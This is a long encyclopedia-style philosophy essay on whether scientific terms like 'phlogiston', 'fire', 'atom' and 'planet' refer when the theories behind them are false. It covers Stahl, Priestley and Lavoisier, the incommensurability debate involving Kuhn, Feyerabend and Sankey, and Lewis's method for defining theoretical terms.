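# Reference and theory change: whether a term refers when the theory behind it is false

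## Fire, phlogiston and what it is for a word to refer

Reference is the relation between a word and its referent, the thing, stuff, kind or quantity that the word picks out. 'Fire' refers to fire. Eighteenth-century chemists used 'phlogiston' for a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned. No such substance exists, so on the usual view 'phlogiston' does not refer and never did.

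Fire and phlogiston look more alike in light of their history. For some two thousand years, most educated Europeans took fire to be an element, one of the few basic substances that make up everything else. They were as wrong about fire as the chemists were about phlogiston. Yet people today say that the ancients were talking about something real, fire, and had mistaken ideas of it, while nobody says this about the chemists and phlogiston. Philosophers disagree about why the two cases differ, and about less settled cases, such as whether the words 'belief' and 'consciousness' would refer to anything if the everyday theory of the mind proved false.

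### From element to oxidation

In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Empedocles counted four elements: earth, water, air and fire. Aristotle adopted the list and classed fire as the hot and dry element. On this view, burning breaks a compound apart and releases its fire, which fits what we see when flames rise from a log and a little ash is left.

In 1667 the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher dropped fire from the list of elements and explained burning by a "fatty earth" present in everything combustible. Around 1700 Georg Ernst Stahl, a professor of medicine at Halle, developed this into a general theory and called the fatty earth phlogiston, from a Greek word for burning. Stahl held that wood is ash combined with phlogiston, and that a metal is phlogiston combined with a calx, the powder left when the metal is roasted in air (now called an oxide). Roasting, on this theory, drives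 the phlogiston out. Heating the calx with charcoal does restore the metal, and the theory explained this by saying that phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so it had to be very rich in phlogiston. The theory also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, by supposing that air can hold only so much phlogiston and that once the air is full, the candle can release no more.

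Tin and lead gain weight when they turn to calx, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory because it held that metals lose phlogiston in the process. Stahl did not pursue the problem. Some of his followers proposed that phlogiston has levity, meaning that it makes whatever contains it lighter, so a metal grows heavier when phlogiston leaves. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fire* (1823) recounts that other chemists, who still held fire to be a substance, attributed the added weight to fire that had entered the metal and stayed there.

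On 1 August 1774 the English clergyman Joseph Priestley used a lens twelve inches across to focus sunlight on the red calx of mercury, and collected the gas that came off. Water did not absorb it, and a candle burned in it "with a remarkably vigorous flame". In his 1775 account, reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Priestley admitted that for months he supposed it to be a form of a gas he already knew. In March 1775 he shut a mouse in it. A full-grown mouse would have lasted about a quarter of an hour in that quantity of common air, but this one lasted half an hour and revived when he held it to the fire. Priestley explained these results by phlogiston. He believed that common air already carries phlogiston from fires and from the breath of animals, so a gas in which things burn better must carry less. He named the gas 'dephlogisticated air'.

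Priestley had described the gas to Antoine Lavoisier in Paris in October 1774. Lavoisier did the weighing in closed vessels, so that nothing could enter or escape unnoticed. He found that burning and roasting use up a gas, and that the weight of this gas accounts for the weight the metal gains. In 1777 he named it oxygen. On his theory, burning adds oxygen to a substance rather than removing phlogiston. By 1789 the great majority of chemists agreed with him. Priestley held out, and in his later writing he identified phlogiston with 'inflammable air', the gas now called hydrogen.

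Stahl was right that something leaves a log as it burns. In the modern account given in Discover's *20 Things You Didn't Know About Fire*, heat drives vapours out of the wood, the vapours combine with oxygen, and the glowing gas heats the wood further, releasing more vapour. But the vapours differ from fuel to fuel, and a metal can be roasted without giving off any. So no single substance in every case plays the role Stahl gave phlogiston.

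### How the class of fires changed

Chemists stopped using the word 'phlogiston' when they gave up the theory behind it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, grouped it with the crystal spheres of old astronomy as concepts that had broken down and left only "dry bones". The word 'fire' stayed in use, but not because the old beliefs about fire were nearly right.

According to Churchland's *Brain Wise*, people once counted almost anything that gave out light or heat as fire, including burning wood, the sun and stars, lightning, the northern lights and the flash of a firefly. They also assumed that all these shared one nature. In fact, wood burns by oxidation, the sun shines by nuclear fusion, lightning is air glowing after an electrical discharge, the northern lights are light emitted by excited gas, and a firefly flashes through a chemical reaction in its body. The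 discovery of oxygen split up the old class and unexpectedly grouped burning wood with rusting iron and animal metabolism, which are also oxidation.

The *Britannica* article supports part of Churchland's list. It reported in 1823 that ordinary people called both the sun's rays and the electrical fluid "elementary fire". Philosophers had not agreed, and the writer could not see why. But on rust and breathing, Churchland overstates the role of oxidation when she writes that it took an understanding of oxidation to show that rusting and burning are the same process. Stahl's theory had already grouped the burning of wood with the roasting and rusting of metals, and Priestley wrote of air loaded with phlogiston both by "bodies burning in it, and animals breathing it". The phlogiston chemists had grouped these processes correctly but explained the grouping by a substance that does not exist.

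Everyday usage only partly adopted the chemists' classification. Hardly anyone now seriously calls the sun a fire, but the word covers only rapid oxidation, usually with flame, and not slow oxidation such as rusting. In the sciences, fire is no longer even a single subject. Pyne (2016), in *Fire in the mind*, argues that fire began to break up as an organising idea with the discovery of oxygen, and that separate disciplines took over its parts.

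Besides having the wrong list of members, people who believed that fire is an element took it for a stuff, when it is something that happens to stuff. This mistake persisted for a time after Lavoisier's work on oxygen. His own table of elements in 1789 included caloric, a weightless matter of heat, and in 1823 the Encyclopaedia Britannica still defined fire as a "subtle invisible substance" that expands bodies and makes them hot. The same article then spends several columns on machines for saving people from fires, including a pole with a rope and basket for bringing them down from upper windows. There the word plainly refers to burning houses, whatever the writer believed about subtle fluids. In the opening definition it stands for the fluid, and a strict reader could say that it refers to nothing there. So the claim that 'fire' referred all along is safer for the word as people used it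 of flames in front of them than as natural philosophers used it of an element.

### Some terms

Two words can have the same referent but different meanings. A word's referent is what it picks out in the world, and its meaning is, roughly, what a competent speaker grasps about the word. 'Inflammable air' and 'hydrogen' name the same gas, but someone could understand both terms without knowing that they do. 'Inflammable air' describes the gas as a kind of air that burns, while 'hydrogen' comes from the Greek for 'water-former'.

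'Phlogiston' is a theoretical term, meaning one that a theory introduces, usually for something nobody has observed. 'Atom' and 'electron' are others. 'Fire' is not one, since people used the word long before they had any chemistry.

A natural kind term stands for a kind whose members share a nature that does not depend on how we classify them. 'Gold' is the standard example, since every gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus. By contrast, Trout (2016), in *Book Excerpt from Wondrous Truths*, mentions the salamander 54 miles southeast of the Liberty Bell as the sort of contrived object that does not interest scientists. Many useful words group things by human interests. Churchland points out that 'gem' is one of them, since diamonds, rubies, amber and opals are all rare and take a polish but have little in common chemically. 'Gem' still refers to them, although there is no chemistry of gems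 as such.

It is hard to say which sort of word 'fire' was before Lavoisier. Suppose an ancient Greek pointed at the sun and called it fire. If his word covered whatever is hot and bright, as 'gem' covers whatever is rare and polishable, then he was right, and the word has since changed its referent. If it covered whatever has the same nature as the fire on his hearth, then he was wrong, and the word may have kept its referent. He would probably have accepted both descriptions, because he had no reason to think that something could fit one and not the other.

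When a belief about a supposed thing proves false, people can conclude that there is no such thing (elimination) or that it exists but differs from what they believed (revision). Chemists eliminated phlogiston but revised their beliefs about oxygen. Lavoisier gave oxygen a name meaning 'acid-former' because he thought it was what made acids acidic. Chemists later found that hydrochloric acid contains hydrogen and chlorine but no oxygen, and they rejected his theory of acids without concluding that oxygen did not exist.

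The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the same contrast between 'ontologically radical' and 'ontologically conservative' changes of theory (an ontology is the set of things that a theory says there are). Its example of a conservative change is light, which physicists came to identify with electromagnetic radiation without denying that light existed. Its example of a radical change is demons, since nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder is enough like a malevolent spirit to count as what people had been calling demons. That is a natural thing to say, but it depends entirely on what counts as 'enough like', and an element is not much like a chemical reaction.

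### Three questions about an old word

Arguments about reference go wrong when people confuse three questions: whether a word is still in use, whether earlier speakers referred to something with it, and whether what they said was true.

A word can fall out of use even though it referred to something. Chemists have replaced 'fixed air', 'alkaline air' and 'vitriolic acid air' with better names, and Le Moyne College lists the modern equivalents as carbon dioxide, ammonia and sulphur dioxide. The absence of 'phlogiston' from modern textbooks therefore does not show whether it referred. Nor does a word's survival show that it referred in its earlier use. Chemists still use 'ether' for a class of organic compounds that includes an old anaesthetic, but nineteenth-century physicists used it for a light-carrying medium that does not exist.

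A term can also refer when the sentence containing it is false. 'Fire is an element' is a mistake about fire only if the speaker has referred to fire. If speakers could refer only to things about which all their beliefs were true, nobody could ever be wrong about anything, because a false belief about a thing would prevent them from referring to it. The problem with 'Charcoal is rich in phlogiston' is different, because there is no phlogiston for the sentence to misdescribe. Philosophers dispute whether such a sentence is false or neither true nor false.

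The three questions seem to get different answers for the word 'atom'. It comes from the Greek for 'uncuttable', and when John Dalton built his chemistry on atoms at the start of the nineteenth century, he took them to be indivisible. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found that atoms contain smaller particles, electrons. By the definition, Dalton's samples had contained no atoms, but chemists said instead that atoms have parts. So the word is still in use, and Dalton referred to something with it, but he was wrong on a central point, that its referent was indivisible, even though this was what the word had meant. Electrons fit the definition better, since no one has ever split one, but nobody proposed that 'atom' had meant electrons all along. The definition alone therefore did not tie Dalton's word to the things that chemists now call atoms.

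### What an account of reference has to explain

Any account of reference must count 'fire', 'atom' and 'oxygen' as referring and 'phlogiston' as failing to refer. The falsity of the old theory cannot explain why 'phlogiston' fails, because the old theories of fire were false too. It is also hard to argue that the phlogiston chemists were more badly wrong, since people who held those theories of fire mistook a reaction for an element and thought the sun was an example of it. A more promising difference is that people could see fire and point to it, while nobody ever saw phlogiston. But this does not explain why 'atom' refers, since Dalton never saw an atom. A follower of Stahl could also point at a flame and say that phlogiston was whatever was producing it, which is a problem for accounts that base reference on causal contact.

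The other response is to deny the usual verdict that the terms of phlogiston theory refer to nothing. In *Experiments on Air*, reported to the Royal Society in 1784, Cavendish set out to explain why common air shrinks in "all the various ways in which it is phlogisticated". The air did shrink, because it lost oxygen, so Cavendish was describing a real process in vocabulary that is supposed to be empty. Priestley's 'dephlogisticated air' also seems, at least on some occasions, to name oxygen. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, accordingly argues that the theory got part of the causal structure of the world right and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Anyone who takes this view has to say which terms referred, and to what. If 'phlogiston' itself is one of them, they also have to explain why chemists were not simply mistaken when they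 concluded that there was no such thing.

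## Theory-laden terms: whether a new theory changes what old words mean

A modern chemist who asks whether 'phlogiston' referred to anything has to state in modern words what Stahl and Priestley were talking about. Around 1960 some philosophers began to doubt that this is always possible. They argued that scientific words are theory-laden, which means that they get their meaning from the theory they belong to. If so, 'air' and 'metal' changed meaning when chemical theory changed, and Priestley and Lavoisier may never have disagreed about air or metal, because they meant different things by the words.

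### Seeing and meaning

Philosophers call both observation and meaning 'theory-laden', and the two claims are easy to confuse. The American philosopher N. R. Hanson made the claim about observation in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that people who hold different theories can have different visual experiences of the same thing. *The language of science* (Sankey 2000) quotes his remark that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball".

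The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1958 that the theories we use to explain what we observe also determine what our reports of it mean, so a new theory brings new meanings. In a 1962 paper he gave the example 'The ball fell down'. He held that a follower of Aristotle's physics who says this means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a follower of Newton means that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass.

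Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A radiologist sees a fracture in an X-ray where her patient sees grey smudges, but when she says the bone is broken, he understands her. If Feyerabend is right, two physicists could have the same experience of a falling ball but mean different things by 'fell'.

The claim about meaning was a bigger problem for the logical positivists, who dominated the philosophy of science at the time. They held that observational words like 'red' and 'smooth' get their meaning directly from experience, and that words like 'electron' get theirs through rules connecting them to observational words. Sankey points out that by the 1950s this view already allowed the meaning of 'electron' to change when scientists revised their theory. But the meanings of 'red' and 'smooth' were supposed to stay fixed, so that scientists could always state in neutral words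 what each theory predicted. If the meanings of observational words change too, scientists have no neutral words in which to state those predictions.

### The argument for incommensurability

In 1962 Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who had become a historian of science, both claimed that some rival theories are incommensurable. The term comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no length goes into both a whole number of times.

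Kuhn had arrived at the idea in the 1940s, as a graduate student baffled by Aristotle's physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* recounts that passages he had taken for nonsense became clear once he stopped reading 'motion' in the modern sense. Aristotle's word covered many kinds of change, including growth, decay and movement from place to place.

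The argument that critics drew from the two men's work runs as follows:

1. The theory in which people use a term fixes the term's meaning.
2. So when scientists adopt a new theory, the terms they keep from the old one change their meaning.
3. A term's meaning determines its referent.
4. So rival theories are about different things, and their statements cannot contradict each other.

Stahl's followers held that metals are compounds, and Lavoisier held that they are elements. If 'metal' had a different meaning and referent for each side, both claims could be true, just as 'Banks lend money' and 'Banks are made of mud' can both be true. There would also be no prediction that one side affirmed and the other denied, so an experiment could not settle their apparent disagreement by testing one.

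An obvious difficulty, which Sankey calls the rivalry objection, is that theories with nothing in common do not compete. Continental drift, for example, does not compete with psychoanalysis. If the phlogiston and oxygen theories shared no meanings, it is hard to see why chemists had to choose between them.

Feyerabend thought that scientists could still test incommensurable theories against each other. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Physicists had long known of it, but the older thermodynamics, which did without molecules, could not explain it. Einstein predicted its statistical pattern from the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the prediction. On Feyerabend's account, the kinetic theory won because it explained something the older theory could not, even though their predictions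 did not contradict each other. But Perrin's result counts against the older theory only if that theory was also supposed to apply to the liquid under his microscope. In that case, both theories were about at least that liquid, which the argument above does not allow.

Neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend accepted that incommensurable theories cannot be compared. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, attributes to both the view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to be compared at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such readings mistaken and cites repeated denials by both men. The misreading is understandable, since Feyerabend had written in 1962 that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise". He meant that their consequences have no logical relation to each other, and he thought the theories could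 still be compared in other ways.

### Whether every change of belief changes meaning

If everything a chemist believes about a gas contributes to what he means by his word for it, then any change in those beliefs changes the word's meaning. Priestley supposed for months that the gas from red calx was one he already knew, and later decided that it was not. On this view, he did not correct a mistake, because his earlier and later words for the gas differed in meaning. Two chemists could never disagree about a gas either, since any difference in their beliefs would give their words different meanings.

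So some beliefs must matter to meaning more than others. Feyerabend confined incommensurability to theories of universal scope whose basic principles exclude each other. He meant theories like Newton's theory of gravitation. Nobody can test such a theory just by inspecting cases, the way an astronomer can test the claim that every planet moves in an ellipse. Kuhn eventually confined incommensurability to changes in how scientists classify things.

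Even with Feyerabend's restriction, the falling ball is a doubtful example. A child who has never heard of impetus or gravity understands 'The ball fell down' and can check it by looking. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton could bet on whether a ball will fall and agree about who won. So the sentence seems to describe where the ball went without implying a particular cause.

Feyerabend could answer that everyday words carry old theories of their own. Throughout the 1960s he argued that people should keep revising their everyday language to fit the best current science. He held, for instance, that the meaning of 'temperature' should come from physics, whatever people feel or ordinarily say. But this recommendation about future usage is not evidence of what the follower of Aristotle meant.

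### Scheffler's reply

In *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) the American philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that terms in different theories can have the same referent even if they differ in meaning. He relied on the distinction between a term's referent and its meaning, which Gottlob Frege called its sense. 'The Evening Star' and 'the Morning Star' differ in sense but both refer to Venus. If one person says the Evening Star is a star and another says the Morning Star is a planet, they cannot both be right, because they are talking about the same body and no star is a planet. In the same way, Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists could disagree about metals as long as both applied 'metal' to iron, tin and lead.

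Kuhn and Feyerabend answered that referents change too. On Frege's view, sense determines reference, so if a description gives a term's sense, the term refers to whatever fits that description. This alone does not undermine Scheffler's reply, since two descriptions can fit one thing, as they do with Venus. But the reply fails when the descriptions exclude each other. If 'metal' meant 'compound of a calx and phlogiston' to a follower of Stahl, and 'element that forms a calx by combining with oxygen' to Lavoisier, then nothing could fit both descriptions, and the two uses of the word could not share a referent.

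However, this defence changes the argument's conclusion. If Lavoisier was right, nothing fits the other description, so the phlogiston chemists were talking about nothing rather than about different things from Lavoisier. Feyerabend accepted this consequence for incommensurable theories, and held that the new theory leaves the old concepts with nothing to apply to.

It is hard to believe that 'metal' failed to refer when Stahl's followers argued about why tin and lead gain weight when roasted, since they were surely arguing about tin and lead. Dalton's 'atom' would also fail to refer, because he described atoms as indivisible. We can avoid these results by letting a term refer to something that fits only part of the description, or by denying that descriptions alone fix reference. Many scientific realists, who hold that science aims at the truth about a world independent of us, took the second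 course, replying to Kuhn that a term's causal history can preserve its referent when the descriptions change.

### Kuhn's narrower thesis

By the end of his career Kuhn claimed much less, and in *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn 1990) he restricted incommensurability to kind terms, including words for artefacts and social kinds as well as natural kinds. He proposed that these terms obey a 'no-overlap principle', under which two kinds can share members only if one kind includes the other, as animal includes dog. No dog is also a cat, so if people found a creature that was both, they would have to redesign part of their classification and could not simply add a word for it. His more realistic example was the duck-billed platypus.

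On this view, translation fails where two communities sort the same things into categories that only partly overlap. Kuhn took an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and none of them covers exactly what 'mat' covers. A French speaker can correctly describe any given cat on a mat, but no single French sentence is true in just the situations where 'The cat sat on the mat' is true. People can still learn both languages, and Kuhn thought that a historian who learns to read old science likewise becomes bilingual. The historian cannot translate everything and has to keep track of which language is in use.

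### 'Planet' before and after Copernicus

In the second century AD, Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the heavens and counted seven planets: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In 1543, Copernicus put the sun at the centre, removed the sun and moon from the list of planets, and added the earth. The two lists share five bodies, but each includes at least one that the other leaves out.

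The sentence 'Planets travel around the sun' is true in Copernicus's vocabulary. In Ptolemy's vocabulary the sun is a planet, so the sentence implies that the sun travels around itself. Ptolemy's 'Planets travel around the earth' has the same problem for a Copernican, who counts the earth as a planet. Each astronomer can reject the other's sentence as it stands without having considered what the other was claiming.

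'The earth is a planet' has a similar problem. Copernicus used it to class the earth with Mars and Jupiter as a body that circles the sun. To a Ptolemaic astronomer, it would mean that the body at rest in the centre is one of the bodies that move around the centre.

'The sun travels around the earth' is different because it does not contain the word 'planet'. Ptolemy and Copernicus used 'the sun' and 'the earth' for the same two bodies, so they contradicted each other when Ptolemy affirmed the sentence and Copernicus denied it. Astronomers could also compare the two theories' predictions of where Mars would appear on a given night. Kuhn accepted such comparisons, and in his later work he insisted that he had only ever meant incommensurability to be local. Feyerabend did not count the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus as a case of incommensurability, because he applied the term only to universal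 theories and a theory of the planets is not universal.

A Copernican might try to translate Ptolemy's claim by listing the seven bodies and saying that they travel around the earth. This translation picks out the right bodies and produces a claim that Copernicus can deny. But it omits that the seven formed a kind, so that a Ptolemaic astronomer would have expected any newly discovered planet to circle the earth too. According to Kuhn, the Copernican also cannot add Ptolemy's 'planet' to his own vocabulary as a second kind term, because it would overlap with the term he already has.

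The no-overlap principle looks too strong as a rule for all kind terms. Diamonds are both gems and minerals, yet neither kind contains the other, since amber is a gem but not a mineral and most minerals are not gems. Kuhn's reasons for the principle fit a smaller group of terms, those that scientists use to state laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought overlapping kinds would give people conflicting expectations about the same object. For example, the sun should travel around the earth if it is a planet in Ptolemy's sense, but not if it is a star in Copernicus's sense.

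Kuhn's later thesis gives a workable way to tell which changes of belief alter meaning. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers added a planet without moving any body from one kind to another. On Kuhn's view, they learned something new about planets but kept using the word with the same meaning.

### Whether the referents changed

Kuhn thought that 'planet' changed its referents with Copernicus. But Ptolemy's list of planets, which included the sun, only shows which bodies he believed to be planets. If 'planet' meant any body that moves against the fixed stars, the sun was one, and the word later changed its referents. If it meant any body of the same nature as Mars and Jupiter, the sun never was one, and Ptolemy was wrong about it. Similarly, when an ancient Greek called the sun a fire, either 'fire' has since changed its referents or he was wrong about the sun.

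Kuhn's other much-discussed example is 'water'. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had claimed that the word applied to H2O in 1750 just as it did in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew what water was made of. Fernández Moreno (1999) sets out Kuhn's objection in *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms*. According to Kuhn, chemists before the 1780s thought that each substance could exist in only one state, solid, liquid or gas, and they took being liquid to be essential to water. Their word therefore applied only to liquid H2O, and ice counted as a different substance. Kuhn's claim was about chemists' usage, not everyday usage.

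Fernández Moreno does not claim that the history is accurate, but he thinks the example works even as a thought experiment. It shows that reference can change, because what counts as the same kind of stuff depends partly on the standard experts apply, and experts can change their standard. But most new theories leave the standard unchanged, so he denies that the example shows what he calls the thesis of reference change, that a new theory always brings some change of reference.

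Fernández Moreno sees two ways to defend the thesis. One is a form of idealism in which each theory has its own world of phenomena and its terms can refer only to things in that world. Kuhn had written in 1962 that supporters of rival theories "practice their trades in different worlds". But Fernández Moreno finds this idealism implausible, and the thesis would then interest only idealists of this kind. The other defence is to require a term's referent to fit all or most of the experts' theory about it. Fernández Moreno leaves it to supporters of the thesis to argue for either position.

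The argument for incommensurability depends on the thesis that a new theory changes what old words mean, and it needs every term to change its referent. If 'sun' and 'earth' keep their referents, rival astronomers can contradict each other even if 'planet' now refers to different things. Kuhn's 1990 address does not depend on the thesis, because he claimed there only that some scientific changes rearrange some kinds.

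### Comparison without translation

Translation can fail even between terms that share a referent. Sankey argues in *Translation Failure Between Theories* (1991) that a translation has to preserve both a term's referent and the way that referent is fixed. A term's referent may be fixed in several ways at once. If no term in another theory could have its referent fixed in that same set of ways, the term has no translation in that theory.

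His main example is 'dephlogisticated air'. Priestley could fix its referent by description, as air that has lost its phlogiston, or by pointing to a vessel of the gas he had collected. He assumed that both picked out the same stuff. Lavoisier could point to the same gas, but in Lavoisier's chemistry nothing fit the description, including the gas in the vessel. Even their pointing differed, because Priestley thought he was pointing at a variety of air, which he considered a single basic substance, while Lavoisier took the gas to be a distinct element. So 'oxygen' does not translate Priestley's term, although both men used their terms for the same gas.

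The British philosopher Philip Kitcher had suggested translating 'dephlogisticated air' as 'oxygen' where Priestley was talking about his samples, and by the description where he was theorising. Sankey objects that this treats the term like the English word 'bank', which a French translator renders sometimes as *rive* and sometimes as *banque*. 'Bank' has two unrelated meanings, but Priestley intended to speak of one substance throughout, and a translation that switches between two expressions loses this.

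Sankey's reason why the word 'phlogiston' itself has no translation is that Lavoisier had no term for anything with phlogiston's role. In the phlogiston theory, burning is the release of a substance that the fuel already contained. Lavoisier also believed that burning releases something, namely caloric, his weightless matter of heat. But he thought that caloric came from the oxygen gas, and that burning was the fuel's combining with oxygen.

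These translation failures occur between the special vocabularies of two theories. English contains both vocabularies, so a historian can explain 'phlogiston' to a modern reader. The theories can also still be compared. When Priestley reported that a candle burned vigorously in dephlogisticated air, Lavoisier could repeat the experiment and agree about the candle, yet deny that the gas was air without phlogiston. Sankey (2000) accepts that some referents change too, though fewer than would change if descriptions alone fixed them. Kuhn concluded from incommensurability that science does not move towards the truth about an independent world. Sankey, a realist, accepts that translation sometimes fails but rejects Kuhn's conclusion.

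## Reference by description

Kuhn and Feyerabend assumed, as Frege did, that a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Philosophers call this the descriptive theory of reference. It easily explains why 'phlogiston' fails to refer, but less easily how 'fire' and 'atom' could refer when speakers' descriptions were partly false.

### Names as abbreviated descriptions

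Frege and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell each concluded that an ordinary proper name is short for a description. They rejected John Stuart Mill's view that a name has a bearer but no descriptive meaning. Mill had pointed out that Dartmouth could keep its name even if the river Dart no longer reached the sea there.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, gave the case for Frege and Russell's view before attacking the view. Nobody alive can point to Napoleon. If someone asks which man we mean, we say that he was emperor of the French in the early nineteenth century and lost at Waterloo, and it is natural to think that this description connects the name to him. The view also explains what people mean when they ask whether Aristotle existed. They want to know whether any one Greek philosopher wrote all, or enough, of the works we credit to Aristotle.

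Frege noticed that speakers may associate different descriptions with the same name. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, and another as Alexander's teacher from Stagira. Only the second finds it trivial that Aristotle came from Stagira. Frege tolerated this variation in everyday talk as long as the descriptions fit the same man, but not in a rigorous science. Ludwig Wittgenstein later asked how much of the Bible's account of Moses would have to be false before he would give up a statement about Moses, and doubted that he had ever decided.

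In 1958 the American philosopher John Searle proposed that a name is associated with a cluster of descriptions and refers to whoever satisfies enough of them. No single description is essential, so historians could discover that Aristotle never taught Alexander. But Kripke observed that if our beliefs about Walter Scott turned out to be much closer to the truth about Salvador Dalí than about Scott, the cluster theory would imply that we had been referring to Dalí by the name "Walter Scott".

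### Lewis's definitions

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis turned the descriptive theory into a general method for defining the terms that a scientific theory introduces. He explained the method with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

A detective tells a household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X later gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before but understand them by the end, so the names must get their meaning from the story. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

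For a scientific theory the method runs as follows:

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[t], where t stands for the new term or terms. Every other word in the sentence is one that people understood before the theory came along. These older words need not describe observations, as the positivists had wanted.
2. Replace the new terms with variables to get T[x]. Anything that makes T[x] true 'realises' the theory.
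3. Form the Ramsey sentence, 'there is an x such that T[x]', or ∃x T[x]. It takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and has exactly the same consequences in the older vocabulary as the original theory.
4. Add the Carnap conditional, 'if anything satisfies T, t does', or ∃x T[x] → T[t]. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, proposed it as the part of the theory that gives the new terms their meaning.
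5. Define t as the one and only x such that T[x].

The fifth step is Lewis's own. Carnap's conditional doesn't settle what t refers to when nothing realises the theory, and when several things do, it implies only that t names one of them. On Lewis's definition, t refers to nothing in either case. He thought this obvious for 'phlogiston' and asked, "What else could we possibly say?" He was less sure about theories with several realisers and proposed a test. If people who learned that a theory had two realisers would call it false, his definition is right; if they would call it true, Carnap's conditional is.

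The method also removes much of the worry that a new theory must change what old words mean. The Ramsey sentence makes a claim about the world, while the definition only settles what to call the thing if it exists. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, points out that people can accept the definition without believing the theory. Lavoisier could therefore use 'phlogiston' exactly as Stahl's followers did and still deny that it existed. The word also keeps its meaning when the theory proves false, just as 'the moon of Venus' makes sense although Venus has no moon.

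### Scoring the candidates for phlogiston

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* notes that formal accounts of this kind assume a theory written as axioms, and that no one has yet managed to write some theories this way. Any short list of clauses for the phlogiston theory therefore involves some choice about what to include. The list below follows Stahl's account of burning, roasting and the recovery of metals, with x in place of 'phlogiston'.

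| Clause | Oxygen | Electrons given up in oxidation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All fuels and metals contain x. | False. Pure metals contain none. | True, though everything else contains electrons too. |
| 2. Burning and roasting drive x out. | False. Oxygen combines with the fuel or metal. | Partly true. Metal atoms lose electrons, but the calx keeps them. |
| 3. Hot charcoal passes x to a calx and so restores the metal. | False. Oxygen passes from the calx to the charcoal. | True, by the usual way of counting electrons. |
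| 4. Air takes up x and can hold only so much. | False. Burning takes oxygen out of the air. | Partly true. Oxygen from the air takes the electrons, and a closed jar holds only so much oxygen. |
| 5. A metal is its calx combined with x. | False. The calx is the metal combined with oxygen. | False. Adding electrons to a calx would not remove its oxygen. |

Electrons are a candidate for what "phlogiston" refers to because chemists now define oxidation as the loss of electrons. When lead turns to calx, each lead atom gives up electrons to oxygen. When charcoal turns the calx back to lead, the lead atoms regain them. The transfer is less complete when wood burns, because the carbon and hydrogen atoms still share electrons with the oxygen, though the oxygen pulls those electrons closer to itself.

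Neither oxygen nor electrons satisfy all five clauses, so by Lewis's definition 'phlogiston' refers to nothing. Oxygen satisfies none of them, but the theory becomes nearly true of oxygen if we reverse the direction of every transfer and swap 'metal' and 'calx'. Electrons move in the direction phlogiston was supposed to move, and they score three out of five if each partly true clause counts as half.

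### Near-realisers

Lewis did not want every small mistake in a theory to deprive a term of its referent. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, but Y actually went at 11:37. The detective's story is then true of nobody, but 'Y' should still name the person who set the bomb. So Lewis allowed a term to refer to a near-realiser, something that satisfies most but not all of the theory, if it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He admitted that the idea is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

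For everyday beliefs about the mind, he made it more exact by requiring a referent to satisfy most of the beliefs, no matter which. By this rule, phlogiston is whatever satisfies at least three of the five clauses in the table. Electrons fully satisfy only two. But if the metal atoms' losing electrons is enough for clause 2, electrons satisfy three, and 'phlogiston' refers to them.

Lewis thought that the phlogiston theory came nowhere near being realised. The count alone does not support him, because it depends on how one divides the theory into clauses. Splitting clause 5 into separate claims about lead, tin and mercury would lower the electrons' score without changing the theory.

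Papineau suggests giving the clauses different weights, so that the referent is whatever gets a high enough total. Clause 5 should surely weigh heavily, since Stahl's followers and Lavoisier disagreed above all about whether the metal or the calx was the compound. If it weighs enough, electrons do not reach the required total. To find out how much weight speakers give a clause, Papineau would ask them what they would say if it proved false. The chemists who converted to Lavoisier's theory said there was no phlogiston, but they gave up the other clauses at about the same time, so their decision does not show how much clause 5 contributed.

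Papineau argues that uncertainty about which clauses define a term usually does no harm. He suggests that atoms are by definition the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that they differ from element to element, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. It may be unclear whether the definition also includes having a nucleus, but the same things satisfy it with or without that clause, so 'atom' refers to them either way. Dalton's false belief that atoms are indivisible would cause more trouble if it were part of the definition. Papineau requires only that chemistry cannot divide them, which Dalton had no reason to distinguish from their being indivisible by any means.

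The term 'electron' also raises the question of how closely a description must fit something for the term to refer to it. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* lists properties that physicists once confidently attributed to electrons, including a definite position and momentum at all times. Quantum mechanics rules this out. A strict descriptive theory would therefore imply that the early physicists were talking about nothing. Few people accept that conclusion, but some philosophers have argued from such cases that our present theoretical terms probably fail to refer too.

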